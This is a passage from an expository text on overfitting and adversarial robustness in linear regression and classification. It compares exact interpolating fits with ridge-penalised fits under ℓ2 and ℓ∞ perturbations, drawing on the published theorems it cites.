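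The table compares this fit with ridge regression. Errors are approximate and exclude the unavoidable label noise.

| Coefficients | Length | Standard squared error | Robust squared error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Exact fit | 10 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.018 | 0.06 |

The penalty works here because the signal is in one strong direction, where the penalty removes little, and the memorised noise is in the weak directions. Hao and Zhang prove that no ridge penalty resolves the conflict when both the input variances and the true coefficients decay slowly from one direction to the next. In that case, a penalty large enough to suppress the memorised noise also removes signal from many weaker directions.

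Under their theorem, either the robust error or the ratio of the standard error to that of the exact fit must grow without limit. This is narrower than the claim that both errors cannot be small, because a penalised fit's standard error could still go to zero, only more slowly than the exact fit's. Hao and Zhang prove that the exact fit is also fragile in lazy two-layer networks.

### Exact fits without label noise

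With no label noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true coefficient vector, so it is never longer than that vector. Hao and Zhang conclude that such a fit is always robust. But Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that it can still be less robust than a fit that leaves some training error.

In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the error in the coefficients has two parts. The parallel error is how far the fit falls short along the true coefficient vector, and the orthogonal error is the weight it puts on irrelevant directions. Standard error counts both equally. An ℓ2 attack that leaves the true value unchanged acts only through the orthogonal part, so robust error gives that part more weight. A ridge penalty shrinks the orthogonal error faster than it increases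 the parallel error.

The benefit of a penalty is modest when there are twice as many coefficients as examples. At ε = 0.4 and with true coefficients of length 1, the formula gives the exact fit a standard test error of 0.50 and a robust test error of 0.77. A penalty of 0.2 raises the standard error to 0.52 and lowers the robust error to 0.75. With eight times as many coefficients as examples, the exact fit has a robust error of 1.09, which is worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero.

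In classification, Donhauser and colleagues study adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks when only one coordinate determines the label. Fitting every example with the largest possible margin gives higher standard and robust error than stopping early or using a ridge penalty. In high dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another, so raising the smallest margin requires spreading weight over many irrelevant coordinates, all of which an ℓ∞ adversary can exploit. Flipping some training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalised classifier because the classifier could no longer fit the data, though a well-chosen penalty worked better.

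### What decides the outcome

Hao and Zhang attribute the difference between their result and that of Chen, Cao and Gu to the amount of label noise. How error is measured in each problem also matters. In the opening example, memorisation increases the length of the weight vector from 16 to 35, so every attack changes the score about twice as much. All of that change would add to the squared error, but a classifier makes a mistake only if the change exceeds the signal's contribution of 320.

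Memorised noise can make even a classifier much less robust if an attack can exploit many of the memorised weights at once. Suppose the signal of length 20 lies in a single coordinate. A classifier that uses only that coordinate withstands ℓ∞ attacks of almost 20. The averaging classifier also has small random weights on the other 99,999 coordinates, so an ℓ∞ attack of 0.04 can cancel its signal. If the signal is spread evenly over all the coordinates, even the best classifier withstands only 0.063, and memorisation lowers this to 0.036. Memorised noise is easier to remove with a penalty when the signal is concentrated, but leaving it in then reduces ℓ∞ robustness far more.

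The positive theorems also require far more dimensions than ordinary image datasets have. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, while the theorems for flipped labels require the dimension to exceed the square of the number of training examples, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10. These conditions may be stricter than necessary, but the theorems do not cover the setting in which adversarially trained image networks overfit.
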